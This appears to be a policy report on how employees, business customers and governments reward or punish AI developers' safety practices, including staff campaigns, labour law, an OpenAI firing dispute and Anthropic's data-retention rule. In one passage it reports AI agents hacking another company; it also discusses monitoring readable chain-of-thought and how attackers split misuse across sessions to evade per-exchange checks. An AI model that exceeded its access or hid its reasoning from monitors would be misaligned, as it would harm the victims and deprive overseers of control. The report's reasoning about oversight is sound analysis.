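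The closest evidence concerns computer science students. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Respondents ranked what mattered to them in a job, named the companies they had applied to, and explained any applications that conflicted with their stated ethical concerns. Most put pay, location and workplace culture ahead of ethical and social issues. One would accept an internship from any employer, however unethical, to avoid becoming homeless. Some respondents with strong ethical concerns still applied to companies that conflicted with them, often because they wanted the money or thought unethical employers were impossible to avoid.

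The survey is a poor guide to what a senior researcher would do. The sample was small, and the questions were about topics such as military work, privacy and the environment, not catastrophic risks from AI. Students also have much less bargaining power than senior researchers. SignalFire estimates that large technology companies hire about 65% fewer new graduates than in 2019. A researcher with several million dollars and three job offers can be choosier, though the survey can't show whether they are.

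### Have developers changed a practice to win staff?

Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that once a few recruits have told the companies they turned down that a responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, those companies almost always become "much more interested" in that practice. He had earlier made the same claim about interpretability.

This evidence is first-hand, but it comes from the person with the most to gain from the story. The essay doesn't name any company that changed or any practice that a company adopted, and becoming interested in a practice is much easier than adopting it. Rivals may also have had other reasons to want interpretability research, which costs far less than delaying a model.

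The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but points out that candidates for jobs at Anthropic have to show that they fit its culture, so they may praise a practice that had little to do with their decision. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice helps with recruitment. They might still adopt it, which would usually be good, but if it failed to bring in more recruits, they would have little commercial reason to keep paying for it.

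The best-documented responses to losing staff involve money and contracts. Nolan cites reports that OpenAI offered bonuses of more than $2 million, and additional shares worth $20 million or more, to stop people leaving for Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI. DeepMind reportedly kept some departing researchers on full salary for six to twelve months so that they could not start work at a rival. These measures are expensive, but they let a developer keep its people without changing how it builds or releases models.

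Amodei refused to match Meta's offers because, according to OODA Loop, he thought it would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. His refusal was a decision about pay rather than a safety practice.

DeepMind even restricted publishing, which its researchers valued. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month embargo on some papers, to stop competitors benefiting from its work. Staff found it harder to publish, particularly when a paper might expose weaknesses in a product. Zeki's researchers think the new rules may have made DeepMind less attractive, and Nolan notes that its recruitment worsened over the same period. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. Outsiders who learn less about a model's weaknesses are also less likely to notice when its developer has skipped a safety practice.

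Resignations can still draw attention to a problem. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto credits Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September 2026 with helping to bring safety concerns into the mainstream. But people who resign can no longer take part in the company's internal arguments, and the colleagues most likely to follow them are often those who would have taken their side.

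## Can employees acting together change a developer's safety decisions?

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, members of Congress called for investigations into the technology, but the company could still build its next model without him. It might have struggled to do so if a few hundred colleagues had left with him. Employees of AI developers have acted together several times since 2018, and in November 2023 almost all of OpenAI's staff forced its board to bring back the chief executive within days. It is much less clear that employees can force a developer to change a safety practice.

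### Why a group has more leverage than its members

Suppose, with invented numbers, that replacing a researcher costs a developer $2 million in recruitment, pay and lost work. If 50 researchers leave one at a time over several years, replacing them costs $100 million and the developer's models come out roughly on schedule. If the same 50 all work on the next model and leave on the same day, replacing them still costs $100 million, but the model also launches perhaps three months late. If the delay costs $500 million in sales, the walkout costs $600 million in total.

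A threat to walk out can work even if nobody leaves. The developer has a financial reason to give in when

p × L > C

where L is what the walkout would cost, p is the chance that the staff would really go, and C is the cost of what they are asking for. If they want the $300 million safety practice from the earlier examples, the developer should agree once it thinks the threat is more than 50% likely to be real. A single researcher puts only $2 million at stake, so the developer would refuse even if it were certain that the researcher would leave.

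Staff will find it hard to make such a threat believable. Employees who don't sign still benefit from a safer company if the campaign succeeds, while those who sign may lose their jobs if it fails, so each has a reason to wait and see how many others join. Signing is also safer when many others have signed, because a company can easily dismiss three employees but can't dismiss nearly all of them.

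Staff at a fairly careful developer also worry that a walkout could hand the lead to a less careful rival. Campaigns that cover several companies, as most recent ones do, avoid this problem. Their employers may find it harder to coordinate a response. Two people told The New York Times, in a report that The Irish Times republished, that AI companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to pause.

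### Shares, secrets and dismissal

Developers pay researchers partly in shares that vest, meaning the employee has to stay for a set period to keep them. At a company with shares as valuable as Anthropic's, a researcher dismissed shortly before a vesting date could lose a fortune. Owning shares also gives staff a reason to dislike delays, because a late model may lower the shares' value. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, gave up equity so he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Few people would do that, so it is probably unreasonable for a campaign to rely on those who would.

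Confidentiality terms make it difficult for employees to organise. Employees who want others to join them in responding to a safety failure have to describe it, and if those people work at other companies, the description may reveal trade secrets.

American employers can also dismiss most workers without giving a reason. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* notes that it was unclear what they were supposed to have leaked. Aschenbrenner claims that the leak allegation was a pretext and that he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board.

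Unions solved some of these problems in other industries long ago. In a discussion of *What if AI safety employees unionised* on the forum LessWrong, one contributor listed terms from existing union contracts. Some contracts allow dismissal only for just cause. Others let shares keep vesting during a strike, or protect workers whose right to stay in the country depends on their job. No researchers at frontier developers appear to have a contract like this.

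### What American labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees in most private companies when they act together to improve their pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces it. The NLRB's published examples of protected employees include an engineer whom a vegetable packing plant fired for reporting safety concerns that affected other staff, and poultry workers who lost their jobs after talking to a newspaper reporter.

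Duff explains in *Work Stoppages in the “New Work” Non-Union Economy* that employees who stop work together in good faith because of a danger to health and safety are also, on the face of it, protected from dismissal. Non-union employees relying on this rule don't have to prove that their fear was objectively reasonable. This would help AI researchers, since experts disagree so much about the size of the risk.

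But the act does not cover supervisors, who are broadly people with the authority to hire, discipline or direct others using their own judgment. Courts have also excluded managers who set company policy. Many senior researchers run teams, so the people whose departure would delay a model the most may have the least protection. The boundary is still in dispute. OnLabor, a blog about labour law, noted that the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had rejected a broad reading of the exception for managers.

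The danger also has to be a workplace concern, and danger to the public often isn't one. In 2004 the Board held that nurses at a New York nursing home had no protection when they reported excessive heat to a state hotline, because they had acted for the patients and not for the staff. By the same reasoning, the law would probably protect engineers who strike over exhausting hours before a launch, but probably not those who strike because the model might help someone make a bioweapon. Researchers who believe that AI could kill everyone might reply that they are in danger too, but no court appears to have ruled on that argument.

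Whistleblower laws fill part of the gap, but they only protect people who report a danger, not those who stop work over it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers frontier developers' employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. They can report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company.

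There is no equivalent federal law yet. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill, would forbid employers to punish staff who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* mentions 22 groups that wrote in favour of the bill, and describes it as a response to the chilling effect of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements that AI companies allegedly use. Under the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back and twice the lost pay. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, the bill was still in committee in June 2026 and would protect warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or the employee's own boss. It might not protect a researcher who took a concern to an outside safety organisation.

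### Five campaigns compared

| Campaign | Demand | Support | Threat | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven protest, Google, 2018 | Leave a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage | More than 3,000 employees | About a dozen resigned | Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons, then dropped the pledge in 2025 |
| OpenAI staff letter, November 2023 | Reinstate Sam Altman as chief executive and replace the board | About 95% of staff | A mass move to Microsoft | Altman returned within days and most of the board left |
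| "A Right to Warn", June 2024 | End nondisclosure terms that silence staff, and let them raise concerns anonymously | 13 current and former employees | None | No common policy across developers |
| "We will not be divided", February 2026 | Refuse to let the Pentagon use models for mass domestic surveillance or for killing without human oversight | Nearly 50 employees at OpenAI and 175 at Google | None stated | Altman said he was seeking similar limits |
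| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US support for international tools to control the pace of AI development | More than 1,100 employees at launch | None | Senior company leaders signed |

The Maven protest is the best-known success, but Google gave up very little. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million, while Google's parent company took in more than $100 billion a year, and other contractors continued the work. The pledge on weapons could have cost Google much more later, but the company kept it for less than seven years. By February 2026, more than 100 of its AI employees were writing to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to ask again for limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

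The OpenAI staff could credibly threaten to leave because Microsoft had offered them jobs where they could do much the same work with the same colleagues. Many also stood to gain from a planned sale of employee shares, which would probably have collapsed along with the company. Employees who walked out over a safety practice would have neither advantage, since the rivals most eager to hire them might be less careful, and their shares would lose value if the protest delayed a model.

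Some of OpenAI's most safety-minded employees seem not to have signed the letter. According to Transformer, these were Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner, Jan Leike and the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe, although Leike did call on the board to resign. By May 2024 eight people known for their concern about safety had left the company. The board had accused Altman of a lack of candour without naming any specific safety practice, so signing the letter did not simply mean opposing safety. But the staff still used their leverage against the board, which was supposed to be able to overrule the chief executive.

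"A Right to Warn", signed by 13 people, called for the freedom to speak out, which employees would need for any later campaign. It argued that developers had "strong financial incentives" to limit oversight and that, with so little regulation, accountability depended on insiders (Stars and Stripes, 2024). In May 2024, after press reports about its exit agreements, OpenAI had already told former employees that it would not enforce their promises not to criticise it.

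The effect of "We will not be divided" is hard to determine. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, the signatories asked the leaders of rival companies to stand together. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* relays a report that Altman had told staff he was working on a Pentagon contract with the same safety limits as Anthropic's, but he may have wanted those limits anyway.

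"Pacing the Frontier" had far more signatures but required much less of employers. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the signatories came from nearly a dozen firms and warned of "a real risk" that AI would progress faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to help develop the means of slowing AI down if that became necessary, but signing did not require anyone to slow down.

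This may explain why so many executives signed. Dario Amodei did, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's AI laboratory. Fortune (2026) adds Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* also lists OpenAI's chief research officer and its head of safety. OpenAI replied that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*). A petition puts little pressure on executives who have signed it, though it can still show a government that the industry would accept rules.

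Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety at OpenAI, later put the number of signatories at 1,386 and guessed that they were 8–10% of all employees at frontier developers. That is an impressive number for a petition, but the share is far below 95%.

### From Coxon's resignation to the OpenAI dismissals

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that can work for a long time without a person directing them, hacked the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI let two nonprofits, Redwood Research and METR, which studies the risk of people losing control of AI, examine its internal records. Their report alarmed Coxon, among many others, and he resigned from Anthropic on September 8.

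One colleague wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public," and another employee remarked that Coxon had said what they had all been saying. Researchers at other developers also began to speak publicly about the danger. Six employees said in a New York Times report, republished by The Irish Times, that some staff were now urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place.

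Two days after the resignation, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She asked people thinking of leaving to consider how they could use their leverage if they stayed. In the same week, Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On September 12, he promised outside evaluators more access, as Anthropic had just done.

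Meanwhile, a smaller group was working on a more technical demand. Current models write out much of their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. New designs might make models more capable but leave less of the reasoning in writing. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report, says Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. By August, Mikita Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar one. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and had permission to talk to Greenblatt.

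On September 1 a news site, The Information, claimed that OpenAI's newest model used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff called in Balesni, Wang and their colleague Tomek Korbak, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to talk to Greenblatt. About a week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them. News of the firings came out on October 1.

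The two sides disagree about the reason for the firings. Korbak, who had been the technical contact for METR's investigation, says OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups. Wang says she was dismissed over access to an executive's email, which the company had given her for recruiting and failed to remove when she asked (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

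OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces an October 9 statement in which OpenAI's research leaders described a breach more serious than anything in the researchers' own account, and said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman later said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. The company has not published its evidence and says it generally keeps employment matters private.

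In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter of October 8 to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni recommended that the company keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers talk openly with outside safety organisations under clear rules. OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger Zvi points out that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it, and suggests watching whether the rules for working with outsiders turn out to be clear and good.

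Even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for the firings, colleagues who don't know those reasons can't tell what might get them fired too. The three wrote that everyone was "left guessing where the line is". According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Wang told the remaining staff that they might be next and urged them to take a stand. Although 394 OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", and staff had been ready to leave in support of their chief executive in 2023, press accounts mention no walkout in support of the three.

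By late October, the reports mentioned no reinstatement or lawsuit. METR had hired Greenblatt, and OpenAI had run a pilot in which people from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems from inside the company. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. Korbak said former colleagues were telling him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns.

### Does leverage shrink as AI does more of the research?

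A walkout disrupts a developer less if its models can continue the work. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The figure is rough, because people still supervised that work and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It also doesn't mean the company could manage without 26% of its researchers.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the delay from a walkout shrinks in proportion to the share of work that AI leads. If AI led 26% of the work in the earlier example, the cost of the delay would fall from $500 million to $370 million, and the total cost of the walkout would be $470 million. The developer would then grant the $300 million demand only if it thought the threat was at least 64% likely to be real. If AI led 75% of the work, the walkout would cost $225 million, which is less than the demand,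 so the developer would refuse even if it were certain that employees would walk out.

Employees' leverage might not fall so smoothly. If a project can't continue without a few people who choose its direction and check the results, those people could stop it by themselves, and a small group can agree on a plan more easily. But they would be senior, well paid and perhaps not protected by labour law. The contributor to the LessWrong discussion expects researchers to have only a "shrinking window" to organise, because AI may soon improve itself with little human help.

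An employer can't legally use other workers or technology to permanently replace people who strike over its unfair labour practices. People who strike for better terms have less protection, though OnLabor's *Automation as Retaliation* argues that courts should treat some automation during those strikes as unlawful too. A developer that had been automating its research for years could easily say that the automation had nothing to do with the strike.

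### What the concessions cost

There is no clear evidence that any of these campaigns made a developer delay a launch or give up a profitable model. Altman's return was probably good for OpenAI's business. In September 2026 he offered to slow down alongside rivals, but OpenAI gives up nothing until they agree. Fear of antitrust law also gives all of the companies a reason to put off asking each other.

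The request to keep models' reasoning readable might require a developer to reject a design that made its models more capable. OpenAI's research leaders agreed that keeping reasoning readable "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI", but they did not promise to avoid such designs if a competitor adopted them. Outside auditors could also find problems that delay a release, but Altman had already promised such auditors when the three researchers wrote their letter.

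Nobody has yet tried the strongest version of the tactic, in which most of the people building a model refuse to continue until their employer adopts a specific and expensive safety practice. This would be most useful at a developer that lags on safety, but it is also least likely there, because researchers who worry about the risks tend to avoid or leave such a company. If the remaining staff are mostly unworried, the developer has little reason to expect that open letters will lead to a walkout.

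## What safety do business customers ask for when they buy AI?

Business customers can press an AI developer to be careful at much less personal risk than the developer's employees can. Bank employees don't lose their jobs or unvested shares by choosing another supplier, and most large companies already employ people to question suppliers before signing a contract. But they developed most of their questions for ordinary software, and many never reach the company that trained the model.

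### The steps of a purchase

Suppose a bank wants an AI assistant that reads loan applications. It could buy access to a model directly from a frontier developer, which would then receive every request below. Or it could buy a finished product from a software firm (the deployer) that pays a developer for the underlying model. The table covers the second case, where the bank's requests are less likely to reach the developer.

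| Step | What the bank asks for | Harm it mainly addresses | Does it reach the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | How the supplier controls access, encrypts files and reports break-ins | Leaked data, outages | Partly, since the deployer answers and names the developer as a subcontractor |
| Certificates | An outside auditor's opinion of the supplier | Leaked data, poor management | Only if the bank asks for the developer's certificates too |
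| Data terms | Limits on who stores the bank's data, for how long, and whether anyone trains on it | Leaked or reused data | Yes, because the deployer can't promise more than the developer allows |
| Warranties | A promise that the product will work as described | Faulty service | Usually not |
| Indemnities | Payment if someone sues the bank over the product | Lawsuits against the bank | Sometimes, if the developer's promise extends to the deployer's customers |
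| Audit and exit | The right to inspect the supplier, recover data and leave | Hidden faults, dependence on one supplier | Audits rarely do, but the developer loses sales if the bank leaves |

The certificates that AI buyers ask about most are probably SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001. For a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The examination must cover security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its processing. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. A developer could get an excellent SOC 2 report without the accountant checking whether its model could help someone make a bioweapon.

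ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, comes closer to that question. It requires a company to run a management system for AI, and to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society as well as customers. But the auditor certifies the company's procedures and not the model. The standard doesn't set a level of danger at which a developer must stop, so a careful company and a fairly reckless one could both pass if each followed its own procedures. (A newer standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, is tied to insurance, and a later section covers it.)

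The contract terms offer customers limited protection. AI suppliers commonly promise that the service will match its documentation, but not that the model's answers will be correct, and they often cap their liability at about a year's fees. If a bank's AI assistant wrongly rejected thousands of loan applicants, the bank would probably bear most of the cost.

Audit rights are also hard to use because large suppliers usually hand over an auditor's report instead of letting each customer send inspectors. European banks have a stronger position because the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires their contracts for critical technology services to include inspection rights and a way to leave the contract. The law is meant to keep banks running, so a bank would use those rights to check on its own data and service.

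### What decides a purchase?

Investors in AI developers sponsored two of the best-known surveys of buyers. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that holds shares in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical decision-makers for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*. In the past year, 11% had switched supplier, 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, and 23% had changed nothing. Menlo concluded that those who switched did so mainly for better performance rather than lower prices. It also ranked Anthropic first in business use, a result that reflects well on its own investment.

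Andreessen Horowitz, which holds shares in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers for *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*. It reported that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability in choosing a model. Security here presumably means protecting the buyer's own data and systems. A developer could do that well without testing for dangerous capabilities, so the finding is only weak evidence that safety attracts customers.

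Some safety research produces what these buyers want. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Dario Amodei told Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that the world also needs such models to avoid disaster. But a bank would see that control as part of the product's quality and would pay a less cautious developer just as much for it.

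### How copyright indemnities spread

Between June and December 2023, nearly every large AI supplier began offering business customers an indemnity, a promise to cover legal claims over their use of what its models produced. Authors and artists were suing AI developers for training models on their work, and companies worried that they might be sued next for using the output. Adobe offered an indemnity to business users of its image generator, Firefly, in June. On September 7 Microsoft promised to defend customers of its Copilot assistants against such claims and pay any resulting judgments or settlements. IBM followed later that month, Google in October, OpenAI and Amazon in November, and Anthropic in December.

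The economics of reputation explain much of this speed. Buyers could read the contracts and see immediately which suppliers had not made the promise. The promise also cost little. Lawyers could draft it in weeks without delaying a model, and Microsoft covered only customers who kept its content filters on and didn't set out to infringe. Copyright owners were mostly suing the developers rather than their customers. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, a claim it would have faced regardless of what it had promised its customers.

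Copyright infringement harms authors and artists, who are third parties to the sale of a model. Customers cared because those third parties might be able to sue them. The indemnity removed that worry, but it paid an author whose work the developer had used only if the author sued a customer and won or settled. It did give developers some extra reason to stop their models reproducing protected work, since they would now pay for more of the resulting claims.

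### The data-retention rule on Claude Fable

In 2026 Anthropic tried a practice that helped it catch dangerous misuse but made its best models harder for some customers to buy. In June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of approved users. In *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Forrester (2026) singled out the models' ability to work on long tasks and correct their own mistakes. It also prepared advice for its business clients on how to discuss the release with their boards.

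Before then, some business customers had contracts for zero data retention, under which Anthropic did not keep their prompts or the model's responses. Anthropic began requiring 30 days of storage for both models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September, explains that storage helps detect attackers who divide a cyberattack into many harmless-looking tasks and spread them over several sessions and accounts. Software that checks each exchange separately and then deletes it would miss the pattern.

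Anthropic promised not to train on the data. According to its help pages, Anthropic recorded every time a reviewer opened a customer's data in a log that reviewers could not alter, and it deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required otherwise. Anthropic applied the rule wherever its models were sold, so customers could not avoid it by buying them through another company's cloud.

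Many customers, especially in regulated industries, disliked the rule. A bank that lets a new supplier hold its data may have to notify its clients and change their contracts. Only people with the right clearance can read certain material, such as privileged legal documents. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes Anthropic's warning that the policy would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

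In August, Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, announced zero data retention for its advanced models, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Less than a month later, Anthropic restored zero retention on Fable for eligible customers while it built a replacement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) described this as backing away after pushback from businesses. About twelve weeks had passed since Anthropic introduced the rule.

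This was the reverse of a race to the top, because a rival offered customers a way to avoid the practice and the leader changed course.

It is harder to tell how much business the rule cost. On October 26, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Zvi, who read the filing closely, points to a discussion of Fable's data-retention problems on page 49 and lists them among the reasons for a disappointing third quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% from the second quarter to the third, compared with 145% the quarter before. The timing fits, since the rule applied for about two of the third quarter's three months.

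But the link to growth is Zvi's interpretation. He also mentions that people disliked several of Anthropic's other models and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He expects a recovery because Claude Opus 5.5 is a better model. The revenue figures don't separate customers who left over data from customers who preferred a rival's model. Anthropic had also exempted its latest Opus model from the rule, so some customers who objected to the rule could have stayed and used that model.

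### What the customers got instead

The replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, reached its first customers on November 23. It still requires the data to be kept for 30 days, but customers can keep it in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud provider, occasionally scans the data for 15 minutes at a time. If it finds signs of an attack, the customer receives the details and decides what to do. Anthropic also receives an alert, but can't see the data behind it.

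This is much better for outsiders than deleting everything, but it is probably weaker than the original rule. If an attacker used accounts at three different companies, each company would hold only part of the evidence, and Anthropic has published few technical details about how its scans would connect those pieces. If the person misusing the model ran the customer's business, alerting the customer would achieve very little.

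Customers did a lot to shape the design. Anthropic consulted more than 100 of them, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. It also worked with the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Their requests mostly concerned who would hold the data, who would hold the keys and who could read the contents.

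OpenAI is testing a system that would hide prompts and responses from the company even while its models process them. Customers with confidential data will probably welcome the system, but it could make misuse harder to investigate unless OpenAI finds another way to detect it.

### How much leverage does a customer have?

A customer's leverage depends partly on its share of the developer's revenue. The research firm Sacra, citing Anthropic's amended filing, reports that the five largest customers brought in about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that none accounted for more than 10%. The New Republic (2026) reports that two customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, accounted for about a fifth. Both reports can be right if each of those two was just below 10%, or if the figures cover different periods. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) says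 that the October version left some customer figures blank and that Anthropic filled in most of the missing financial information on November 2.

Most other customers have very little leverage on their own. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September. Together they spent $26.1 billion, an average of about $2.2 million each, or roughly 0.006% of Anthropic's revenue. The top five each brought in about 5% on average, some 800 times as much. Losing a typical large customer would make little difference to Anthropic, so it was important that so many objected to the retention rule at once and that the banks had an organisation to negotiate through.

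Fast growth weakens them further. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports a net revenue retention rate of about 900%, meaning that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spent about $900, including those who had cut back or left. Most of that growth may have come before June, but the retention rule didn't make customers as a whole stop buying.

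Anthropic has promised to pay its suppliers for years ahead. Its contractual obligations came to $895.4 billion in the November filing. But many business customers pay according to how much they use a model, so they can cut their spending long before a contract ends. A developer with fixed bills and customers who can leave quickly has good reason to listen to complaints.

A customer that uses several models can leave one supplier more easily. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 37% of respondents used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. A company with a second supplier can move its confidential work there within days. It may keep using the first supplier for everything else, in which case that developer loses only part of the account.

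Analysts disagree about how easily a customer can move the rest. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* describes falling prices and growing use of open models, which anyone can download. Open models handled more than half of the text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, in August 2026, up from 13% in April, although Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending there. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that companies have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so deeply into their systems for testing and releasing software that it would stay in place even if they switched models. Both could be true of the same customer, which might send simple tasks to the cheapest model and keep its programming tools.

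Customers' ability to switch easily between AI developers doesn't necessarily favour safety. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest reported quarter came from models less than six months old. A developer that held back a new model for six months of extra testing would be selling an old one to customers who could easily buy something newer. Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less constrained rivals. A company that downloads an open model may have no contract to cancel if the developer proves careless.

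### Whose harm do buyers care about?

Buyers mostly demand protection from harm to themselves and seldom from harm to third parties, but data protection and copyright are two important exceptions. The people whose loan applications the bank's assistant reads are third parties, but the bank insists on protecting their data because regulators would punish it for a leak. Copyright worked in much the same way. When the law makes a buyer responsible for harm to someone else, the buyer passes the demand on to its supplier.

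The other exception is a buyer who might also be a victim of misuse. Criminals who misuse a model may well attack banks, so a bank has a selfish reason to want the developer to monitor other customers. This could explain why the banks helped to redesign Anthropic's monitoring instead of asking the company to drop it. One customer that took part, apparently Wells Fargo, said it had helped "because our industry needs them". Anthropic chose which endorsements to publish, so they are not a fair sample of what customers said in private. Its account of the customers' objections is believable, though, because those objections were inconvenient for the company.

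Neither exception helps much with a bioweapon. Everyone is a possible victim, but no single buyer gains enough from a safeguard against one to pay for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a biological safeguard costs each of 11,900 customers $10,000 a year in wrongly refused requests and prevents $1 billion a year in expected harm to the world. Together the customers would pay $119 million a year, far less than the harm prevented. But a bank that would suffer a millionth of that harm would save only $1,000 a year for its $10,000, so it would sensibly choose a supplier without the safeguard. A government buys on behalf of many of the people who would be hurt, so it has more reason than a bank to insist on the safeguard.

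## Do governments and consumers reward or punish safeguards?

The US government has not always used its buying power to encourage safeguards. In early 2026 Anthropic insisted on keeping two safeguards in its terms for military customers. The Pentagon then stopped buying from the company and barred defence contractors from using its models in military work. Many consumers took Anthropic's side, and within a day of the split with the Pentagon, Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

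### Two limits on military use

Anthropic began supplying the US military in June 2024 and says it was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks. Anthropic was one of four AI companies that won Pentagon contracts in July 2025, each capped at $200 million, according to Rahman (2026) in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*.

The department was then using Claude under a policy written for government customers. In September 2025 it insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the company agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a person approving each target.

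Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* gives different reasons for the company's limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The company thought current models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger American soldiers as well as civilians. It considered such surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. Both limits therefore protected third parties, but only the one on weapons also protected the customer to some extent. Anthropic added that, as far as it knew, neither limit had affected any government mission.

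The Pentagon did not want a supplier to decide which lawful things the armed forces could do. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him asking CNBC, "who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" The restrictions he described are much broader than the two in Anthropic's statement, and he may have been thinking of the company's ordinary terms of service.

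The government's position has some merit even if Anthropic's account is accurate. Voters can remove the officials who control the army but not the managers of an AI company. A commander also needs to know before an operation whether the software will refuse an order. Dario Amodei accepted part of this argument. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports his view that the military should make operational decisions, and that his exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas".

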